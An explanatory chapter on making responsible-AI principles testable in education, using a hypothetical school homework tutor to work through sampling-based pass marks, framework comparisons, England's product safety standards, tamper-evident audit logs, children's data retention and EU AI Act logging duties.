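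## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

An education authority that asks examiners to re-mark a sample of AI-marked papers has to decide beforehand how much disagreement between the examiners and the AI it will accept. Without that figure, it will have no way to tell whether the system passed. It also has to decide which errors matter most, who will act on the results and which records to keep in case a candidate appeals.

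Anyone who puts a principle into practice faces similar decisions. They can be arranged in seven steps:

1. Choose the principle.
2. Name the people it should protect in this setting and the harms they could suffer.
3. Write a testable requirement.
4. Choose a control.
5. Set a pass mark for the test.
6. Name an owner, who has to act if the system fails.
7. Decide what evidence to keep.

Schools seldom complete these steps in a single pass. A school may learn at step 4 that its supplier cannot provide the control, and then it has to rewrite the requirement or find another product.

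### IEEE 7000

Engineers have had a formal method of this kind since 2021, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7000, its *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*. It applies to any technical system, with or without AI. A design team carries out five processes:

- **Context:** describe how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
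- **Values:** ask those people what matters to them, and rank the answers.
- **Requirements:** turn the most important values into "ethical value requirements" for the system and the organisation behind it.
- **Design:** look for ways the system could fail those requirements, and choose controls that reduce the risk.
- **Transparency:** tell the people affected how the team has dealt with their concerns.

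The team asks questions drawn from three traditions of moral philosophy rather than simply adopting a ready-made list of principles. The questions cover what benefits and harms people expect, how the system might change their character over time, and which duties it might lead someone to neglect. Parents discussing a homework tutor might first mention wrong answers, then the risk that children get into the habit of asking for help before trying. A general list of principles would probably cover wrong answers but could easily miss this habit.

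The team records each value in a register with the requirements that follow from it. Someone who later wonders why the tutor waits for a pupil's first attempt can trace that feature back to the parents' concern.

IEEE 7000 prescribes a process but sets no minimum result. Two teams could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about whether to store pupils' conversations, so following it does not show that a company's product is safe. The method suits organisations that design systems and can spare staff for interviews and workshops. A school that buys a finished product controls only the settings, the contract and its own procedures, and the seven steps are a shorter way to make those decisions.

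### A homework tutor in a school of 1,200 pupils

Suppose a school of 1,200 pupils buys an AI homework tutor. Each pupil asks it ten questions a week for 38 weeks, so it gives 456,000 answers a year. If 1% are wrong, that is 4,560 errors, and teachers will probably hear about only a few.

The school's choice to start with the principle of accountability is already a value judgement. If it had started with privacy, its first requirement might have been to delete conversations quickly.

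Next, the head teacher asks who could suffer if nobody can account for one of the tutor's answers. One pupil might lose marks for repeating the tutor's mistake. A teacher might face a complaint because the tutor contradicted her lesson. Another pupil might get poor answers in his home language, and his parents may never complain. The school decides to deal with lost marks first. Because this favours families who speak up, the school also lets teachers dispute an answer on a pupil's behalf.

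"Accountability" then becomes a requirement: **a named teacher can retrieve any disputed answer, with its source and model version, within one school day.** The school still has to define the terms:

- An answer is "disputed" once a pupil, parent or teacher questions it, even in a conversation at the classroom door.
- The "source" is the page or document the tutor used, or "none" if the model produced the answer without one.
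- "One school day" ends when school closes on the next school day, so a complaint on Friday afternoon is due by the end of Monday.

Under this wording, a teacher retrieves the record, so the pupil depends on staff to see it. The school could have let pupils retrieve their own answers, but it wanted an adult to explain the mistake. A pupil who distrusts that adult might reasonably prefer to retrieve the answers directly.

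As the control, the school has the supplier give every answer a reference number, store the answer with its source and model version, and give the named teacher a page to search these records. The school also considered a stricter design in which the tutor answers only when it can cite the school's own materials. This would prevent some errors, but pupils would more often get no help. The choice depends on whether occasional wrong answers are worse than frequent refusals.

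"Any disputed answer" implies that every retrieval must succeed, but the school cannot test all 456,000 answers, so it can test a random sample. If 5% of answers could not be retrieved, the chance of retrieving every answer in a random sample of *n* would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which is just under 5% for 59 answers. If the teacher retrieves all 59, the school can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its answers cannot be retrieved.

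To bring that limit down to 1%, she would have to retrieve 299 answers without a failure. At four minutes each, 59 answers take about four hours and 299 take about 20. Five percent of the year's answers is 22,800, and 1% is 4,560. The school weighs the extra assurance against another 16 hours of a teacher's time and settles on 59 answers a term, with the test failed if any one of them fails.

A random sample consists mostly of ordinary answers, but disputes may be more common around a change of model or when questions include photographs. The school therefore adds 20 answers from those categories, where faults are more likely. These additional answers cannot be used to estimate a percentage for all answers.

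The head of computing becomes the named teacher, with a substitute for when she is away. A deputy head owns the requirement and runs the test, so that the head of computing, who retrieves the answers, does not assess her own work. He can suspend the tutor if it fails, because otherwise parents could blame him but he could not act. The school made him the owner instead of the supplier, which understands the software better, because parents can walk into the school and ask him what went wrong.

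As evidence, the school keeps each term's test results, a description of every failure, and a record of what it changed afterwards. It also records when each real dispute arrived and when the teacher found the answer. To protect its pupils, the school does not keep extra copies of the sampled conversations, which may contain personal remarks. It accepts that an outsider will therefore have less to check.

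None of these choices follows from the word "accountability". Another school could reject them all and still endorse the OECD's principle, as we would expect from Mittelstadt's argument about principles and requirements. But because the choices are specific, a parent who thinks one school day is too long, or that pupils should see their own records, can now make that case to the governors.

### Four attempts in education

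Four texts written for education cover part of this sequence. *Towards an Operational Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (Morales Tirado, Mulholland and Fernandez, 2024) is intended for universities that use data about students, for example to predict who may fail. *A Multistakeholder Framework for Responsible AI in Educational Platforms* (2024) addresses African conditions. It was published by CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Kenya.

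Syed's *TEAS* (2026) proposes a "Trusted Educational AI Standard" for AI tutors and similar systems, but no standards body has issued it. The fourth text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), is official guidance for England. It sets product safety standards mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges.

| Step | Morales Tirado and colleagues | CIPIT | Syed | Department for Education |
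|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | Seven | Six | Four "pillars" | Thematic standards, from filtering to manipulation |
| **People and harms** | Students and staff; biased or wrong predictions | Learners, including refugees and those with poor connections | Students who cannot spot errors or who stop thinking for themselves | Learners of different ages and needs; detailed harms |
| **Requirement** | Mostly prompts to write one | Broad actions | Broad, with some testable parts | Many testable features |
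| **Control** | Several, including audit logs | Several, including labels and incident reports | Citations and inspectable reasoning | Many, including alerts and time limits |
| **Pass mark** | Left to the university | None | Scores, but no threshold | Seldom stated |
| **Owner** | Left to the university | A broad group for each action | Not assigned | Mainly the supplier |
| **Evidence** | Logs and periodic assessments | Records of data and use | Sources that an institution can check | Logs, reports and published plans |

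Morales Tirado and colleagues at the Open University in Britain compared 11 existing frameworks and policies, including ones from Google, Microsoft and British universities. They found seven common principles and then reviewed 45 studies to see how universities had applied them. Eighteen studies focused mainly on privacy and only three on accountability. None of the studies gave clear guidance on who should do what when a system harmed someone.

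The resulting framework is a grid that lists actions for each principle at each stage of building a system. For accountability, a university defines roles and an approach to auditing at the start, designs a procedure for escalating problems, builds in audit logs, tests whether the controls work and reassesses them after release. This order of work is useful and would remind a team to think about logs before the software is finished.

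Many of the boxes leave the hard decision to designers. One reads "Select a definition of fairness", which is where the college with day and evening students got stuck. Another tells designers to withhold predictions that miss an accuracy threshold but doesn't suggest a threshold. The team acknowledges that the framework is incomplete because they found few real examples, especially for accountability.

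CIPIT's main contribution is to assign actions to regulators, technology providers and users. The actions fall under six principles that it developed with people from ten African countries. CIPIT says providers should offer offline functions and versions for slow connections, tell people how accurate a system is, and keep records of data characteristics so that others can trace outcomes. It says regulators should require human rights impact assessments and investigate safety incidents.

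These groups are too broad to be made responsible for a requirement. CIPIT counts universities, teachers and "learners of all ages" as users, then asks users to "keep a comprehensive record" of how they use a platform. A ministry would presumably give that job to schools rather than young children, but it has to say so. CIPIT also asks providers for "rigorous testing" without saying which result should keep a product out of classrooms. It discussed the framework with experts, officials and teachers, which can show whether they find the actions sensible but not whether the actions work on a real platform.

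Syed's four pillars are verifiability, stability, auditability and pedagogical soundness. Some of his requirements are close to testable. For instance, a tutor should cite specific sections of approved sources and give the same core explanation of Newton's second law however a student words the question. Syed says he has defined what trustworthiness requires but not yet how to measure compliance.

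An appendix reports a first attempt at measurement. Four AI models answered five questions about a document on mathematical optimisation, and a fifth model scored the anonymised answers out of 15. A small model that also received a structured map of the document's symbols and equations averaged 13.8 points, while a model ten times its size that received only the document averaged 12.4.

The scoring favoured the small model because full marks for citations required references to individual entries in the map, which only that model had. Citations account for one point of its 1.4-point lead. Syed discloses that he founded the company whose software made the map. Even with neutral scoring, five questions about one document would be weak evidence.

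The appendix has no pass mark either, so a college could not tell whether the small model's score of 2.2 out of 3 for guiding students with questions is enough. Syed argues that a system that fails one pillar is untrustworthy however well it does on the others, but adding up the scores lets good citations compensate for poor teaching.

### England's product safety standards

Of the four, the Department for Education goes furthest in turning principles into testable requirements. It published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025 as a set of "expectations" that described outcomes without prescribing how to reach them. On 19 January 2026 it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) reports that many of the additions reflect discussions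 with students.

For products that learners use directly, the Department's expectations on monitoring and reporting include the following:

- The product records prompts and responses and analyses its own performance.
- It alerts staff when a learner reaches or tries to reach harmful content, or discloses a possible safeguarding problem.
- When it blocks harmful content, it immediately tells the learner why, in language suited to their age.
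- It produces reports on prohibited content that non-expert staff can understand.
- It shows teachers how long each learner uses it, how often learners ask it to do their thinking for them, and how personally or emotionally they engage with it, without revealing what they wrote.

The Department expects developers of learner-facing and teacher-facing products to carry out "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses. They should test new versions or models for safety before release, and products should consistently perform as intended. Every product also needs a risk assessment and a formal complaints procedure.

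Some of these standards are almost ready to use as tests. A product should require the school to enter contact details for its safeguarding lead, the person responsible for protecting pupils from harm, and should confirm them before activation. An inspector could test this in minutes by trying to activate the product with the field empty. The Department also expects time limits that learners cannot bypass, and lets teachers override them if the product records the reason. That standard specifies a control, who can override it and what evidence to keep, and lacks only the length of the time limit.

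The lack of a pass mark matters more for other requirements. Filtering should work "effectively and reliably", urgent alerts should reach the safeguarding lead within "an agreed timescale", and a tutor should reveal a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". If a pupil types "no idea" and the tutor shows the solution, two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether the tutor complied.

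The Department is working on this kind of problem. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined scenarios and product designs for an online resource that will illustrate the standards. Such examples can considerably narrow the meaning of "genuine", as court judgments do for "reasonable care", but a supplier still would not know how many failures in a thousand attempts are too many.

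A spelling game and an open-ended chatbot carry different risks, which is a good reason not to set one pass mark for all products. The Department already sorts products into seven named uses, such as digital assistants and assessment tools, so it could set separate pass marks for each use, beginning with the most serious harms.

The invented school would still need its own requirement, because the Department's description of activity logging covers prompts and responses but does not mention the source of an answer or the version of the model. The homework tutor could satisfy that description and still fail the school's test on all 59 answers, so the school should require both the source and the version in its contract.

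Certification may make pass marks harder to avoid. On 10 November 2026, the Department set out plans for a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the Department would run the scheme and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies join. The plans cover AI tutors, and companies would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Whoever decides whether to certify a tutor will need to know how much risk is acceptable after the company has minimised it.

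### The shortage of indicators

Setting a pass mark requires a measure, and education has few agreed measures for AI. *Governing AI in Education*, by Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, compares documents from the European Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO, UNICEF, the World Bank, and international and European standards bodies. It covers documents published or updated between 2018 and September 2025, and codes them on subjects such as data protection, assessment, procurement and monitoring.

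They found broad agreement on aims and safeguards, but persistent gaps in support for places with few resources and in indicators specific to education. An indicator is something people can measure repeatedly to see whether a situation is improving, such as the share of pupils who can solve a similar problem without the tutor a week later.

UNESCO wants institutions to evaluate their use of AI, and the OECD notes that indicators are needed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires continuous monitoring and improvement. A university could meet that standard by tracking complaints and system failures without checking whether its students were learning less.

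Without common indicators, each supplier can choose its own. One might report that 90% of pupils like its tutor and another that pupils finish homework 20% faster. A school could not compare the two or tell from either figure whether pupils had learned anything. Chumachenko and colleagues want international organisations to agree on shared indicators and evaluation methods that also cover accessibility, wellbeing and teachers' workload.

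Their review identifies gaps in the documents, but schools may measure things the documents omit. It leaves out the African Union and national guidance, and it ends before England's January 2026 update. The Department for Education has since filled a small part of the gap by addressing two things that can be measured, the time pupils spend on a product and their requests for it to do the thinking. These measures show how pupils use an AI tutor, but a school would need a separate test to find out what they have learned.

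### The objection that testing shrinks a principle

With measures like these, people may come to treat the part of a principle they can count as the whole of it. In the invented school, the deputy head could report a perfect retrieval record for three terms while pupils who lost marks by repeating the tutor's mistakes never got them back. Accountability includes answering for a harm and putting it right, but the school has tested only whether it can find a file. The perfect score may even make matters worse by giving governors less reason to ask further questions.

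The education frameworks provide some evidence for this concern. Syed used compliance with the required output format as a stand-in for stability, rather than asking the same question repeatedly. A tutor could format every answer correctly and still contradict itself from one day to the next. Morales Tirado and colleagues left student agency and cultural values out of their seven principles, partly because their sources defined these two less clearly. Students might consider agency more important than some of the seven they kept.

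Chumachenko and colleagues warn that relying on standards first can lead to "compliance minimalism", in which an organisation does only what it needs to pass. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational technology platforms, argued in evidence to the British Parliament that checks based on documents do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It called for verification of how systems behave.

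These are good reasons to write better requirements, but they do not make an untested principle safer. Deng and colleagues found that companies tend to put responsible AI work behind product deadlines, and a commitment that nobody can check is easy to postpone. The pupils who lost marks would be no better off if the school had promised "accountability" and kept no records. With the retrieval test, they at least have the disputed answer when they ask for a correction.

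The school can reduce the danger by writing down what each requirement leaves out. Beside the retrieval rule, it might note that the rule does not test whether the answer was right or whether the school repaired the harm. It can then add a requirement to correct any affected marks within five school days of confirming an error. The principle remains useful because people can cite it to argue that a requirement is too narrow.

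A requirement can also call for judgement instead of a number. Twice a year, two teachers and two older pupils could read 40 anonymised conversations and write down whether the tutor had helped each pupil think. The head would have to reply to the governors in writing. An inspector can check that the panel met and that the head replied, and the panel can still notice things that nobody had thought to measure.

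Where the school does use numbers, it can check one against another. Suppose the tutor detects when pupils paste in text instead of writing their own, which the Department for Education lists as a sign of offloading. Detected cases fall from 30% of sessions to 10%, which would look like success on its own, but scores on a short quiz taken without the tutor stay the same. Pupils may have started retyping text they would once have pasted.

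These additions take time, and a busy panel could approve 40 conversations as carelessly as a teacher approves 120 essays, so the objection still partly holds. For student agency in particular, a school may find no measure it trusts. It would then do better to leave agency as an open question for the panel than to report a weak score, such as the number of times pupils change the tutor's settings, as a measure of agency.

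## Audit logs and traceability

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system and its users did. The panel of teachers and pupils needs one to read 40 of the homework tutor's conversations, and the head of computing can retrieve a disputed answer only if the log still holds its source and model version. The school and its supplier have to agree on what the log will contain before pupils start using the tutor, because nobody can recover details the software didn't save.

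### From a pupil's question to a stored record

Suppose a 12-year-old at the school types "Why does ice float?" one evening. The tutor's software handles the question in seven steps:

1. It notes the time, gives the exchange a reference number and replaces the pupil's name with a code.
2. A filter checks the question for harmful content and for signs that the pupil needs help.
3. A search program looks for relevant passages in the school's textbooks.
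4. The software combines the question, the passages and the supplier's standing instructions into a prompt, the text it sends to the language model.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. A filter checks the answer.
7. The software writes the record to the log, then shows the answer to the pupil.

If the last step showed the answer before recording it, a crash in between would leave the pupil with an answer missing from the log. Recording the answer first prevents this, but a fault in the log then stops the tutor for everyone. This school has good reason to accept occasional interruptions because it has promised to retrieve any disputed answer.

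The stored entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 108,391 | Which exchange is in dispute? |
| Time | 10 November 2026, 18:42:07 | When did the pupil get the answer? |
| User | Pupil K7F3 | Did the same pupil ask anything else? |
| Question | "Why does ice float?" | What did the pupil ask? |
| Retrieved passage | *Science 8*, third edition, page 41: "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." | What material did the model receive? |
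| Model version | 5.1 | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Prompt version | 14 | Which standing instructions applied? |
| Answer | "Ice floats because it is less dense than water. Water shrinks by about 9% when it freezes (*Science 8*, page 41)." | What did the tutor tell the pupil? |
| Filter result | Question passed, answer passed | Did the safety checks run, and what was the result? |
| Teacher action | None | Had a member of staff stepped in? |

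The second sentence of the answer is wrong, since water expands when it freezes. The entry helps the school find the fault because it includes the passage that the search program found. The passage was correct and the model's answer contradicted it, so the supplier needs to check the model or its instructions. If the textbook had contained the error, the school would need to correct the textbook. If the search had returned a page about the *Titanic*, the supplier would need to fix the search.

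Version numbers and page references are useful only while someone keeps the text they refer to. If the supplier has overwritten the text of "prompt version 14", the school can't use that label to find out what the prompt was. Similarly, "page 41" may lead to a different paragraph in the fourth edition.

When a teacher corrects the answer two days later, her correction should get its own entry, number 112,846, which refers back to entry 108,391. She should not fill in the last field of the old entry, because a log that staff can edit is weak evidence. An OWASP security standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), says that logs of important actions by AI agents should include who approved the action, when, with what details and with what outcome. The same four items would suit a teacher's correction.

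Text logs take up little space. If pupils used the tutor twice as much as the school expects, they would have 24,000 exchanges a week. At 4 kilobytes each, these would take up 3.84 gigabytes over a 40-week year, so a cheap memory stick could hold several years of records. The school will spend far more on staff time to protect the records, answer requests for them and read them.

### Tying an answer to a curriculum passage

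The search in step 3 is part of a method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training, and usually nobody can tell which page a sentence came from.

To prepare, the supplier splits the school's textbooks into short passages, each with its own identifier. A program converts every passage into a long list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each pupil's question the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The question about floating can therefore match the passage on page 41, even though the word "float" does not appear there.

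If the supplier also records which curriculum unit each passage belongs to, a teacher can trace the answer from its reference number to page 41, and from there to the unit on solids, liquids and gases. She can then see whether the tutor is teaching material her class has not reached.

The log shows only that the model received the passage. The model may not have used it, or may have misstated it or mixed it with something from its training, as it did with the shrinking water. A school therefore needs to measure separately how often answers have a reference attached and how often that reference supports the answer.

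**Coverage** is the share of answers that carry a reference, and **support** is the share of those references that back up the answer. Suppose two teachers check 100 of the tutor's answers against the passages cited. They find references on 95 answers, and in 76 of those the passage supports the answer. Coverage is 95%, but support is 76 out of 95, or 80%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that "95% of answers come with a source" even though one in five of those sources doesn't support the answer.

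The supplier could easily raise coverage without improving any pupil's answer. If it made the software attach the nearest passage to every answer, and the five new references were irrelevant, coverage would rise to 100% but support would fall to 76%.

Teachers need a rule for answers that the passage only partly supports. In the answer about ice, for example, the passage supports the first sentence and contradicts the second. A strict rule would count the whole answer as unsupported, while a rule that scored each sentence would give it half credit. The school can choose either rule but should use the same one every term. It should also ignore small changes in the results, because with only 95 referenced answers in the sample, the true level of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

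Support is also different from accuracy. A supported answer can repeat a mistake from an old textbook, and one of the five answers without a reference may be correct. The measure shows a teacher whether she can check an answer against its source, which saves time when a parent complains, but she still has to know whether the source is right.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A log is poor evidence if the supplier can secretly change an entry after a complaint. Engineers often guard against this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good function even a one-letter change produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same code under SHA-256, the most common hash function.

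In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) + record(i))

Here record(i) is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, h(i) is the resulting code, and the plus sign joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value.

In a toy version, each record is a two-digit number, the starting value is 50, and H is the remainder after dividing by 97. Putting the starting value in front of the first record, 12, gives 5012, which leaves a remainder of 65. That 65 then goes in front of the second record.

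| Entry | Record | Number to divide by 97 | Hash | Hash if someone changes record 2 to 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5012 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 45 | 6545 | 46 | 55 |
| 3 | 31 | 4631 | 72 | 02 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 55 for the second entry, but the log still has 46, so she knows that someone has altered that record or its hash. If the culprit replaces 46 with 55, the third entry's hash no longer matches, so he has to recalculate every later hash as well.

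If he controls the whole log, he can do that, and the forged chain of 65, 55 and 02 will pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so that person could rewrite the log from any point. The administrator could also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain, as the first two in the toy log do without the third.

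Someone outside the supplier therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. The school could have the supplier email both to the chair of governors every Friday. If the chair's email gives "3 entries, 72", and the supplier later produces a three-entry log ending in 02, or a log with only two entries, the supplier would have to explain the difference. The email takes almost no effort, but it protects only the entries made before the latest one was sent.

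Replaying a hash chain reveals that entries were cut from the end of a log only if the auditor already knows where the log should end. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) therefore slightly overstate what their design can do when they write, in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their design allows for outside time-stamping services, which would solve the problem, but treats them as optional.

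### Events that never reach the log

Even a chain with an outside copy protects only the events the software records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal". The recorder protects the events it receives but cannot ensure that it receives all of them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that inspecting a log more closely cannot establish that it is complete. If the homework tutor gives 12,000 answers in a week and logs them all, the log and its hash are identical to those it would produce if it gave 12,001 answers and failed to log the last. Anyone who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, but "the log is complete" is true only in the first. The correct verdict is therefore that completeness cannot be determined from the log alone.

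Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which an agent's own software kept a log protected by a hash chain. The hash chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers introduced, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed all of them. The test was small, but its result is consistent with the argument.

A school can check the tutor's log against a second record that the tutor's software does not write. The company that provides the language model presumably charges for each request, so the school could ask it for a weekly count. If the log has 12,000 entries and the model company counted 12,040 requests, the tutor's supplier would have to explain the other 40. The reason may be innocent, such as the software repeating requests after a slow connection. The count would have to come directly from the model company, because a supplier that provided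 both figures could make them agree.

This affects the deputy head's termly test, in which the head of computing has to retrieve 59 answers. If the deputy head draws his sample from the log, he can find incomplete records but not missing ones, because every answer he picks is already logged. He could instead collect reference numbers from pupils' homework, or ask the tutor some questions himself and look for the entries the next day.

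Zhao recommends settling such matters before anyone opens the records. By Zhao's definition, a claim about an AI system is auditable when it specifies the policy, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The "undecidable" option keeps an auditor from treating a lost record as proof of wrongdoing, but the auditor must state which record would have settled the question. Zhao has not tested the method on a working system, and the proof assumes that the second record is accurate. The method still gives the school a better claim than "our logs are tamper-proof", which schools have reason to distrust when a supplier says it.

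### What traceability requires beyond a log

The entry about ice shows what the tutor did, but not why the supplier replaced version 5.0 of the model a week earlier, or why the tutor answers such questions outright instead of asking the pupil to think first. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that traceability has to cover these reasons too. It requires people to establish how a system worked, and how and why its makers created it, so that they can explain its behaviour.

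Kroll studied how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the word "traceability", derived a set of software requirements from them, and found gaps between these requirements and the available tools.

By Kroll's standard, a school needs records of decisions as well as answers. Ojewale and colleagues propose a form these could take for language models, an "audit trail" that puts technical events and human decisions into one sequence. The technical events include training runs, test results, releases and prompt changes. The decisions include approvals, waivers (permission to skip a normal safeguard) and formal statements, for instance that the supplier has a licence for its data. The trail records each decision with the name of the person who made it, the reasons and any conditions.

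They illustrate the need with an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it. In many organisations, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

For the homework tutor, the decisions around the faulty answer might produce these entries:

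- **2 November.** The supplier tests model 5.1 on 500 science questions and records 14 wrong answers, against nine for version 5.0.
- **3 November.** The product manager approves version 5.1 because it costs less to run, on condition that someone repeats the test within a month.
- **3 November.** Version 5.1 replaces 5.0 in every school.
- **10 November.** The tutor gives answer 108,391.
- **12 November.** The head of computing corrects it.

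If the governors can see the recorded decisions as well as the exchange log, they can ask why the supplier released a model that had done worse in testing. With the log alone, the wrong answer looks like bad luck. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes a related distinction for software teams. A record can link a component to the reason it exists, but people have to judge whether that reason was good. Here, they have to decide whether the supplier's saving was worth five extra errors in 500.

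The supplier may refuse to show a school its internal test results, and the model's developer will probably refuse to show its own to the supplier. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each company publishes a signed reference to its own record with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the test report. If a dispute later forces the company to produce the report, anyone can check that it is the original. This would move the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe a little further away, but only if companies agree to take part.

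To show that the idea is practical, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. It records training runs, requests to a model and the approvals that managers type in, and links these records in a hash chain. The library was not designed to keep entries confidential, so a school would have to add encryption and access controls before using it for pupils' conversations. They leave to future research how auditors and regulators would use such an audit trail, and whether having one changes how developers behave.

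Even a complete audit log doesn't explain why a model made an error. It can show that the model received the right passage and then wrote something false. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes explainability, which concerns whether people can interpret a model's decision, from traceability, which concerns whether they can reconstruct how a system used its data.

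Engineers can get closer to the cause of an answer by running the same request again with only one thing changed, such as a clearer passage. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets out what a log must contain for such a replay, which it ranks a level above putting the steps in order. Most monitoring software can already put the steps in order. Replay is much harder for a school's supplier, because it rents a model whose developer may withdraw old versions and may not let customers repeat the random choices behind an answer.

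### Protecting children's records

The logged text used to settle a dispute can also reveal a child's private life, as the girl's remark about her father does in the history tutor's log. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping as little personal content as possible, preferring details such as times and versions to full text, and making sure the log is not used to monitor users.

Data with codes instead of pupils' names is still personal as long as the school holds the list that matches the codes to pupils. The school should store that list separately and record each time someone uses it.

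It can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. One possible schedule is:

| Record | Who may read it | When the school deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of questions and answers | The head of computing, once someone disputes an answer | Four weeks after the end of term, when complaints close |
| List matching codes to names | The school's data protection officer | At the same time as the text |
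| Times, versions, passage numbers and filter results | The head of computing and the deputy head | After two years |
| Alerts about a pupil's safety | The safeguarding lead | When child protection rules allow |
| Record of who opened the log | The deputy head and the governors | After two years |

Software can delete text from a log without breaking the hash chain if the chain includes a hash of the content instead of the content itself. If the chain included every word of an exchange, removing the girl's remark about her father would break it at that point, and an inspector could not tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents that chains the hash and stores the encrypted text separately. When the retention period ends, the system clears the text, leaves the row in place and adds an entry to record the deletion. The chain still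 verifies, and the log still shows that an exchange took place.

A school that copies this design should watch for two weaknesses. The hash of a short message can reveal the message, because someone could hash a few thousand likely messages and look for a match. The supplier can prevent this by adding a random number to each message before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the text. Old backups may also contain the text, so the supplier has to delete it from them too or destroy the key that decrypts them.

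Parents and pupils will also want to see the records. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and in many countries older children can use that right themselves. A 15-year-old may have asked an AI tutor about something she has not told her parents. If her father requests the log, the school should consider her interests before releasing it. The school will make a better decision if it has written its policy before the first request.

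The supplier may also want the conversations to improve its product. UNESCO's warning about misusing learners' data, commercially or otherwise, applies here. The contract should state which of the supplier's staff can read the text and for what purpose, and whether the supplier may use it to train a model. A school cannot easily verify a ban on training, so the safest course is to give the supplier as little identifiable text as the service needs.

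### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union will legally require logs for some educational systems. The European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, states that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer, here the school or university, monitor it in use. The provider is normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

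The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no similar list for essay marking, so an essay-marking company must make its own case that its log provides an appropriate "level of traceability", a term the Act doesn't define. Zhao similarly criticises Article 12 for requiring records without specifying which ones would settle a given claim.

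Technical standards may fill the gap. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Until these standards are published, a school would be wise to list the log fields it requires in the contract.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) places a matching duty on deployers. Six months may be too short in education. If a university marks an essay in June and a student appeals the following January, a provider that keeps logs for only six months will already have deleted the record. The university could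 argue that an "appropriate" period for marking lasts until appeals close, but it would be easier to set a retention date in the contract.

The duty to keep logs is also limited to those "under their control". A college that uses a marking service on the supplier's computers may control no logs, and its duty to keep them would then have little effect.

### Which educational systems count as high-risk

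The Act's third annex lists four educational uses. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples on either side of the line:

| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions | Software that evaluates university applications | A chatbot that explains the entry requirements |
| Evaluating what students have learned | Software that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the learner uses |
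| Assessing what level of education someone should receive | A tool that recommends a beginner or advanced class to teachers | A tool that suggests courses to students from their stated interests |
| Detecting forbidden behaviour during tests | A system that watches candidates through facial recognition | A plagiarism check on homework |

A system that falls under one of the four uses can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a minor task. The Commission gives the example of a program that averages grades teachers have already awarded. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as software that assigns children to schools by analysing their personal details.

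The essay-marking system in the imaginary university department is high-risk because it proposes marks. The homework tutor is harder to classify. As long as it only answers pupils' questions and nobody uses its output for grades, it resembles the tools that the Commission does not count as high-risk. But the Commission does count a learning assistant as high-risk if it produces reports with grades at the end of each unit and teachers use them to decide final marks. The tutor could become high-risk if its supplier adds such reports, even if the model and the pupils' conversations stay the same.

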